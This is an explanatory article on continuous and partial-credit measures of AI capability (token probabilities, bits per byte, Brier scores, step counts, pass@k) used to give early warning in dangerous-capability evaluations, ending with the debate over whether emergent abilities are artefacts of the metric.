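# Continuous and Partial-Credit Measures of AI Capability Before Pass-Fail Success

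## Pass-fail tests and the need for earlier signals

A pass-fail score gives an AI model 1 if it completes a whole task and 0 if it does not. The score stays at 0 until the model first succeeds, however much the model improves before then. This matters most for dangerous tasks, where nobody wants the first success to come as a surprise. A continuous measure can take many values, so it can change while the model is still failing. One example is partial credit, which scores the share of a task that the model completes, as in school exams.

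### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or nearly do, something that would make severe harm possible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties the test to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the risk justifies costly safeguards. It leaves the choice of thresholds to research on how attacks might unfold. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and work a model carries out on its own, such as AI research.

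Evaluators hardly ever test the harm itself, because they can't, for example, ask a novice to build a bioweapon with a model's help. They use proxy tasks instead: multiple-choice questions, open questions that experts mark, trials that compare people working with and without the model, and tasks for an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program around the model that calls tools and feeds the results back to it. The time and resources these tests need vary a great deal. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, comparing a new model with an older one on automated tests takes days. Checking for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to an attack can take a couple of weeks, and simulating a large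 part of an attack takes so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model.

These evaluations use pass-fail scoring at two points, the first of which is the individual task. For example, an agent asked to repair a program succeeds only if the program then passes its tests, which a computer can check in seconds. Such tasks often have many conditions. *FACET* (2026) tests agents on terminal tasks, which they do by typing commands to a computer. A run fails if any condition is unmet, and only 20.94% of completed runs met every condition.

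A developer has to either release a model or hold it back. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators set their thresholds at the design stage and define them clearly enough that experts who see the results will agree on whether the model has crossed them. This seems right, since a company under pressure to launch could otherwise argue about the threshold after seeing the score. But a yes-or-no decision can be based on a graded score with a threshold, so the recommendation doesn't require evaluators to score the tasks themselves as 1 or 0.

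### What a row of failures leaves open

A model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $K$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^K$, and the upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. For larger $K$, the bound is roughly $3/K$, the rule that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies to a run of 128 failures. The success rate could still be about 2.3% after those failures, which would matter if an attacker could run the model thousands of times.

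Real models with the same pass-fail score can differ a good deal. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computer jobs, such as reproducing a research result or repairing a data pipeline, and split each job into subtasks with their own checks. Ten of the models fully completed none of the jobs. Each run was scored from 0 to 1, and Li and colleagues count a job as solved at 0.95. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached that mark, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 (62.8%) fell in between. Two models, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, solved nothing even by this looser standard, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and came close five times, once scoring 0.94, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

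### Tokens, loss, scaling and elicitation

Some continuous measures use the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, then chooses one. It computes these probabilities whether or not its final answer is right. A model that answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France may have given "Paris" almost as high a probability, or almost none.

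Pretraining is the first long phase of training, in which the model learns to predict general text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does so. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. A probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum and a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69, so lower loss means better prediction. Developers can follow a close relative, perplexity (the number $e$ raised to the power of the loss), on scientific or technical text while training is still going on. The Frontier Model Forum values it as a more continuous reading that is available before ordinary benchmarks are of any use.

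Loss falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data and model size. This regularity, known as scaling, lets them fit a curve to the losses of small models and predict the loss of a larger one before training it. Particular abilities do not always improve as smoothly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that some appear only at larger scale, which makes them harder to forecast from small models. Researchers dispute how far the choice of metric explains these "emergent" jumps.

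Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. It can change results greatly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory-overflow flaws. With a better harness from another team, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They conclude that evaluations give lower bounds on what a model can do, since a model may fail a test only because nobody has found the right way to elicit the ability.

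There is no agreed standard for how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the standard at the effort a motivated attacker would make, but doesn't specify how much that is. This problem also affects graded scores, because when a new model completes more steps than an old one, part of the gain may come from the harness.

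### One task and two failing models

An invented task shows how the main families of measure differ. A folder holds a year of disorganized readings from a village weather station, and the model has to find the date of the hottest day. It must complete ten steps, and a mistake in any of them ends the run: (1) unpack the archive, (2) pick out the right station's files, (3) join the monthly tables, (4) delete duplicates, (5) convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, (6) correct for the change to summer time, (7) remove readings from a faulty sensor, (8) fill the gaps from a neighbouring station, (9) compute daily averages and (10) report the date.

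Suppose a task has ten steps, and success at one step does not affect the next. Model A gets each step right half the time, and Model B gets each step right four times in five. A's chance of getting through all ten steps is $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand, and B's is $0.8^{10}$, about one in nine. If an evaluator runs each model once, both will usually fail and receive a pass-fail score of 0.

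The evaluator could instead show each model its own unfinished work, ask for the date, and record the probability the model assigns to the correct one. Suppose A assigns it 0.3%, about the chance of a blind guess among 365 days, and B assigns it 5%. Both models would still write a wrong date.

She could also let each model try repeatedly and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 20 attempts, it is about 2% for A and 90% for B. Pass@k can detect successes that are too rare to turn up in a single run, but it does not measure progress before the first success.

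Counting steps needs no luck of that kind. In its failed runs A completes one step on average, and B completes 2.8.

Finally, she could use the milestone method. She prepares ten starting points, each with the earlier steps done correctly, tests the models on each step separately, and multiplies the success rates. This gives 0.1% for A and 10.7% for B. A few dozen tries per step would give a rough estimate, while measuring A's chance directly would take thousands of full runs.

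| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail score, one run | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the correct date after a failed run | 0.3% | 5% |
| Success in at least one of 20 attempts | 2% | 90% |
| Average share of steps completed in failed runs | 10% | 28% |
| Milestone estimate of end-to-end success | 0.1% | 10.7% |

B scores higher than A on all four measures, but the size of the gap varies widely. B scores almost three times as high on steps completed and 110 times as high on the chance of finishing the job. The milestone estimate is exact here only because the steps in the example are independent. In real work, a sloppy early step often spoils a later one, and a test that begins from a prepared starting point misses this effect.

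### Moving early, predicting success, indicating harm

People who rely on continuous and partial-credit measures tend not to separate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the measure changes before success, that the change predicts success, and that the measure is informative about harm.

The easiest thing to show about a measure is that it moves before models begin to pass. Researchers only need to check whether it separates models that all fail, as it separated Kimi K2.6 from Grok 4.20.

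Prediction is harder, because a model can do most of a task and still be unable to finish it. A hypothetical Model C might always get the first seven steps of the weather task right but never the eighth. It would complete 70% of the steps, far more than B, but would never reach the date, however many times it tried. Something similar happens in *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work in which a model scores zero on a task if it misses any mandatory criterion. On the 158 tasks where the top model, Opus 4.6, scored zero, it still met about 60% of the non-mandatory criteria. It extracted the right data and formatted it well but missed what the problem was about.

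Li and colleagues expect near-misses to be an early sign of progress as models improve. That is plausible, but their data cover one set of models at one time, so testing it would require data from later models. Within their data, average score and share of jobs solved rank the models in only moderately similar order (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Barnett and Thiergart doubt the idea of relying on precursors, the lesser abilities expected to appear before a dangerous one. If some third factor produces both kinds of ability, they may arrive together.

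No task score, graded or pass-fail, can show how much harm a model could enable unless there is also evidence about attackers and their circumstances. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a simulated attack is very useful to someone who can do the tenth, but may be no use to anyone else. Even full success in a simulation doesn't account for obstacles such as restricted materials and specialised facilities, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the limits of benchmark tests.

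### Why developers and governments want notice

Safeguards take time to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides them into deployment mitigations, which make a released model harder to misuse, and security mitigations, which stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Thieves who have the weights can remove many of the deployment mitigations with further training, so security has to be in place early. For some abilities, safeguards are needed even before release. The Frontier Model Forum points to models that might act in unexpected ways during testing, and to abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated adversary stole the model during training.

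Google DeepMind (2024) built its first safety framework on this reasoning. It promised "early warning evaluations", frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level of ability. If a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise evaluations. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer, and Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. An April 2026 update to the post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) also announced "tracked capability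 levels", which are set lower and should help identify less extreme risks sooner.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains similar commitments. It is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements, and to act when they can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most full evaluations. A company whose only evidence was scores of zero on pass-fail tests would have little basis for estimating when its models will reach a higher tier.

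*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends evaluations that capture gradual improvement, for example through milestones in agent tasks. Developers cannot test constantly, so they set a buffer in months or computing power and look for a result that indicates a model is that far from the threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models the testing process mathematically, finds that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the present frontier and tests for more severe abilities, to limit how late they notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Even when an estimate is good, competition between laboratories may leave the people who receive it unable to act on it.

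The buffer between the precursor and the dangerous ability also has to be large enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe how it could fail even if every test is run on schedule. If the buffer is smaller than expected, a model could cross it between one evaluation and the next. Researchers therefore need to measure how much warning time they get from a graded score, such as the number of steps completed in a simulated cyber attack.

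## The probability a model gives to the correct answer

Many tests of dangerous knowledge use multiple-choice questions and are usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. Each question is scored pass-fail. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities can also measure how close it came to the right answer. There are several ways to do this, and one may show a model improving when another does not.

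### Log-likelihood and bits per byte

Suppose the correct answer to a question $x$ is a text $y$ made of $\ell$ tokens. The evaluator places the answer after the question and reads off the probability the model gives to each token in turn. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

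If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and then gives the second 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. Its log-likelihood, the sum of the two tokens' log-probabilities, is −2.30. Pretraining loss is computed from the same kind of sum, but here the sum covers only one answer to one question, and the model doesn't have to write that answer.

Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens helps, but models split text into tokens in different ways. Bits per byte divides by the length in bytes instead, the units in which computers store text (an ordinary English letter takes one):

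$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{B \ln 2},$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes in the answer and $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. The byte count is the same however a model divides the text, which is why *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenizers, uses it. A probability of 0.001 for "whirlpool bath", which is 14 bytes long, comes to 0.71 bits per byte. Lower is better.

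*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probability a model gives to the correct answer is a steadier measure than the usual scores. Its signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread of scores between models by how much the score fluctuates near the end of a single training run. For models with a billion parameters, switching to this probability, expressed as bits per byte of the correct answer, raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The ratio improved most on tasks that small models cannot do at all.

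Length also affects which option counts as the model's choice. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) scores each option both by its total log-probability and by that total divided by the option's length in bytes, and the two rules can pick different options. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues report that averaging log-probability over tokens, with no change to the model or the questions, raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. The same change lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

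### From log-likelihood to accuracy

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out the steps that turn a log-likelihood into an accuracy score. They start by exponentiating the log-likelihood of the correct option to get its probability, $p^{\text{vocab}}$. They call this the probability over the vocabulary because it is the option's probability among everything the model could have written.

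Next comes renormalisation. The evaluator discards every text except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The correct option $c$ then has the relative probability

$$p^{\text{choices}}(c) = \frac{p^{\text{vocab}}(c)}{\sum_i p^{\text{vocab}}(i)},$$

where the sum runs over all the listed options. Finally, the option with the largest relative probability becomes the model's choice. Accuracy on the question is 1 if that option is $c$ and 0 otherwise.

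The Brier score also uses the relative probabilities but skips the final choice. It adds up the squared errors over the options:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i \left( \mathbf{1}[i = c] - p^{\text{choices}}(i) \right)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = c]$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and putting everything on one wrong option scores 2. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) notes that the Brier score is less sensitive than log-likelihood to very small probabilities on the true answer. On a question with two options, suppose the relative probability of the correct one rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Its logarithm goes up by 6.9, but the Brier score only falls from 2.000 to 1.996. That is a drawback in an early-warning measure, because a new ability may well first appear as a change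 among tiny probabilities.

A hypothetical question with two options shows how the measures can give different results. An earlier version of a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.03, with the rest going to text outside the two options. A later version gives the correct option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.08.

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
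|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 | Better |
| Log-likelihood | −3.91 | −3.22 | Better |
| Relative probability | 0.40 | 0.33 | Worse |
| Brier score | 0.72 | 0.89 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | None |

The probability of the correct option has doubled, but that of the wrong option has grown faster, so the correct option's relative share has fallen. The model is now twice as likely to write the correct option when it answers freely, but it is further from choosing correctly when it has to pick from the list.

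### Continuous measures that are hard to predict

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. They tested five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family, then looked at how these correlations were distributed over the questions in each benchmark.

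On ARC Challenge, the harder counterpart to ARC Easy, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. Renormalising the probabilities reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score then made little or no difference, while switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

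The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the full ordering of the measures, from log-likelihood, the most closely correlated with compute, to accuracy, the least. They did this across benchmarks, model families and four ways of summarising the correlations. The ordering held at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlation, 85.6% with Spearman and 90.4% with Kendall.

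Relative probability and the Brier score are continuous, but they are much harder to predict from compute than the log-likelihood they come from. Most of the predictability is therefore lost before anyone turns the score into a 1 or a 0. The two measures are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the question right when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, and wrong when it is all on one of them. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

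Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this. Errors cancel in an average when they are equally large in both directions, but a shift of probability from one wrong option to another may change the result completely or not at all, depending on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of each wrong option on each question changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together, so such predictions might be possible, but they left them to later work.

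Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *DataDecide*, which used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. On five of ten benchmarks, the plain probability of the correct answer was a better predictor at small scale than accuracy. Relative probability, though also continuous, performed much like accuracy. As the small models approached the target size, however, accuracy and relative probability tended to become better predictors than plain probability.

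A strong correlation with compute is also limited evidence of ability, because larger models predict almost all text better. The log-likelihood of a correct answer could rise only because the model has become better at English or at the subject's vocabulary. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues covers only multiple-choice questions, and it measures correlations across models whose scores were already known, without trying to forecast a new one. Forecasters do use these quantities, however. For example, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the correct choice.

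Wrong options can also carry information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions, with a separate curve for each option showing how its appeal changes with ability. In one ARC Challenge question, the correct answer is "the Sun", and "Saturn" is a plausible mistake that reflects partial knowledge. Using only the incorrect responses, they ranked the language models almost as they did with the full data (a rank correlation of 0.943). In the invented example above, the wrong option's rise from 0.03 to 0.08 might therefore be a sign of progress, if the model used to give nonsense and now makes a mistake that a student might make. The relative probability of the correct option can't distinguish this kind of progress from a model becoming more firmly wrong.

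### Memorised answers

A model may give the correct answer a high probability because the question and its answer were in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training models on a large collection of web text, with and without added test questions. They chose at random which questions to add and how often to repeat them, up to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. Performance on unseen questions from the same benchmarks improved little or not at all, and it got worse on WinoGrande, a test of filling a blank with the right word.

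A continuous measure is more exposed to this problem because it is more sensitive. With passages from Wikipedia, Wei and colleagues could detect memorisation from a model's loss after four copies, while a test of whether the model could reproduce the passage word for word showed a difference only after 16. An evaluator could therefore see log-likelihood on a public set of biology questions climb well before accuracy moves, because the model has memorised some of the text rather than learned more biology.

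Evaluators can check for memorization by changing the form of a question. If the gain disappears, the model had probably memorized a particular text. When Wei and colleagues added multiple-choice WinoGrande questions to the training data and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also failed to answer the originals.

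### Correct answers in unusual wording

The opposite error occurs when a model gives the correct answer a low probability because it favors another way of expressing the same idea. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub". Since probabilities must add up to 1, the probability given to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath". For the same reason, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America but chose "Canada" when the correct option read "U.S. of A."

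They correct for this by dividing the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so the ratio measures how much the question raises that probability. This correction increased the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy.

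Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can change a model's choice. If a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other text. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", adding it to that option would bring it to only 0.45, still below 0.55. When the prompt included the answer options and two solved examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions.

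That result is reassuring for measuring accuracy, but less so for tracking the log-likelihood of one exact wording when the prompt leaves out the options. As a model learns more about baths, it may give more probability to "bathtub", which could lower the score for "whirlpool bath". Accepting several wordings would make the measure fairer, though nobody can list them all.

Relative probability has a related weakness when more than one listed option is correct. The models tested in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave the most probable correct option 55 to 74 percentage points more, on average, than the least probable correct one, so a low share for an answer does not necessarily mean the model treats it as wrong.

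### Gains that come from format

A model can also give the correct option a higher probability because it has learned what an answer should look like. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the lists of answer options from MMLU without the questions, and the total probability on those options rose from 0% to about 67% on average. Accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the questions raised accuracy by about 12 points but the total probability on the options by only 3.

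Renormalisation removes this kind of gain. If a new format makes every option ten times as likely, the factor of ten cancels and the relative probabilities stay the same. Although renormalisation weakens the link with compute, it also filters out changes that have little to do with knowing the answer. A rise in both log-likelihood and relative probability is therefore better evidence of growing ability than a rise in log-likelihood alone.

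Relative probability still reflects some differences in style as well as ability. Fei and colleagues point out that two models can rank the options identically while one spreads its probability widely and the other puts nearly all of it on the top option. Models may also give more probability to a position on the list, such as option A, whatever it contains. Fei and colleagues estimate both effects separately from ability, but this requires the probabilities of all the options, and some commercial services return only the 20 most likely tokens.

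## The argument that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

A model family's accuracy on a task can stay at the level of guessing over several model sizes and then rise steeply. Some researchers think the larger model has gained an ability that the smaller ones lacked. Others think the models were improving all along and the accuracy score didn't show it. The second view is more hopeful for people who test for dangerous abilities, since it implies that a better measure would have given them warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

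### The 2022 claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of performance against training compute, performance stays close to random up to some scale and then rises sharply to well above random. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted this rise by extending the curve from the smaller models.

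"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, another Google model, later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without the change they had proposed, so the flat scores of smaller models had given little indication of how a larger one would do.

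Wei and colleagues noted that exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, can make many small gains look like a jump. On six tasks, they also found that loss was improving in models whose scores were still near random. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer.

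### From token accuracy to a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric produces many of the reported jumps. They start from scaling: as a model family grows, its loss per token falls smoothly. For illustration they let the loss follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, which makes the probability of getting one token right

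$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. This probability climbs towards 1 with no jump anywhere.

Exact match requires all $L$ tokens of the answer to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is

$$p(N)^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $L$ makes the curve steep. For an answer of 50 tokens it gives these figures:

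| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer | Chance of no perfect answer in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | Almost 0 |

When token accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of a perfect answer becomes more than a hundred times as large.

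Small test sets make the jump look sharper. The lowest score above zero on a test of 100 questions is 1%, so a model with a token accuracy of 0.90 will probably score zero, just like a model at 0.80. Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had models of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last step was a 26-fold increase.

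If this is right, the jump should vanish when a researcher scores the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, which is about $L(1-p)$ and falls linearly as $p$ rises.

Some well-known results are consistent with this argument. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the models would get about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Accuracy per digit would then rise much more gradually than accuracy on whole answers, especially considering that the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one.

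Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a pass-fail score as the chance that some continuous quantity $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For these questions, $Z$ could be the correct option's lead over the best wrong one, with $\tau = 0$. As $Z$ grows steadily, the answer to a single question changes suddenly from wrong to right. But accuracy over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, and a smooth loss curve doesn't explain why they would.

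### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models on multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with model size.

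They also generated more test questions. With the larger test sets, every model scored above chance, even on accuracy, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts. The smaller models had been succeeding at rates too low to detect with the original tests.

The evidence that the curves are smooth is weaker than the evidence that small test sets are misleading. Each curve has only four points, so it can't show what happens between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues see irregularities in several of the edit-distance curves. They also object that the chart of the enlarged test plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. That objection is partly misplaced, because the claim was that accuracy follows the curve $p^L$, which itself rises steeply. Their complaint that the paper gives no error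 bounds or statistical test for this match is fairer.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their second test on BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. They then checked a list of emergent abilities hand-labelled by Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade (ordinary accuracy).

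The cutoff for the emergence score was strict. Berti and colleagues point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the required 100. The hand-labelled list avoids this problem and gave much the same result.

A bigger difficulty is that the 92% figure means little unless we know how often researchers used those two metrics. If most tasks were scored with one or the other, most jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the lack of jumps under the other metrics is also evidence for their argument.

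They had access to LaMDA's outputs, so they could rescore them directly. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this demonstration.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump from smooth progress, but not that it did so in any particular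 language model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Errors that come together

The formula assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on what a researcher uses the formula for.

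Suppose a model gets every token right in 80% of its 50-token answers and half the tokens wrong in the rest. Its average token accuracy is 90%, for which $p^L$ predicts a success rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 80%. Averaging over easy and hard questions causes the same kind of error. An evaluator who relied on the formula would expect the first successes on a dangerous task much later than they would occur.

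The main argument does not require token errors to be independent. The probability of an exact answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and this product can rise steeply even when every token probability rises smoothly. This holds for each question when a model answers directly by sampling tokens from its probabilities. The argument is less useful for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because many different lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer.

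In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave three models about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They report that the simple formula, which assumes a constant, independent error rate, does not fit the results well. In their alternative, small errors build up inside the model, and a wrong token appears when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones, though more slowly than an exponential would. This alternative changes the shape of the accuracy curve but keeps the basic idea of the metric argument, because a smooth quantity still underlies the threshold.

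Token accuracy can also change during a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a dictionary. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce the same drop. Inserting errors into a model's earlier answers led it to make more mistakes later, except in recent models that reason before answering.

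When step accuracy declines over a long run, a forecast based on accuracy on short tasks will overestimate performance on long ones. Extra mistakes after the first lower the average step accuracy, but they don't reduce the chance of a perfect run, because the first mistake has already ruled one out.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors mostly occur at a few key tokens that the rest of the text depends on. It also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which is why accuracy declines more gently in its account. Uneven error rates alone would hardly slow the decline, since the model must still get every key token right. If the assumption holds, $L$ should be the number of key tokens, which nobody knows for most tasks.

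### Picking a metric after seeing the results

With enough metrics to choose from, a researcher can probably find one under which almost any jump looks smooth. Token edit distance is especially open to this criticism. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 may be only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but is off by 7,000. Wei makes a similar point about 15 + 23 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to the critics. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he sees little use in giving it partial credit and considers any rule for doing so arbitrary.

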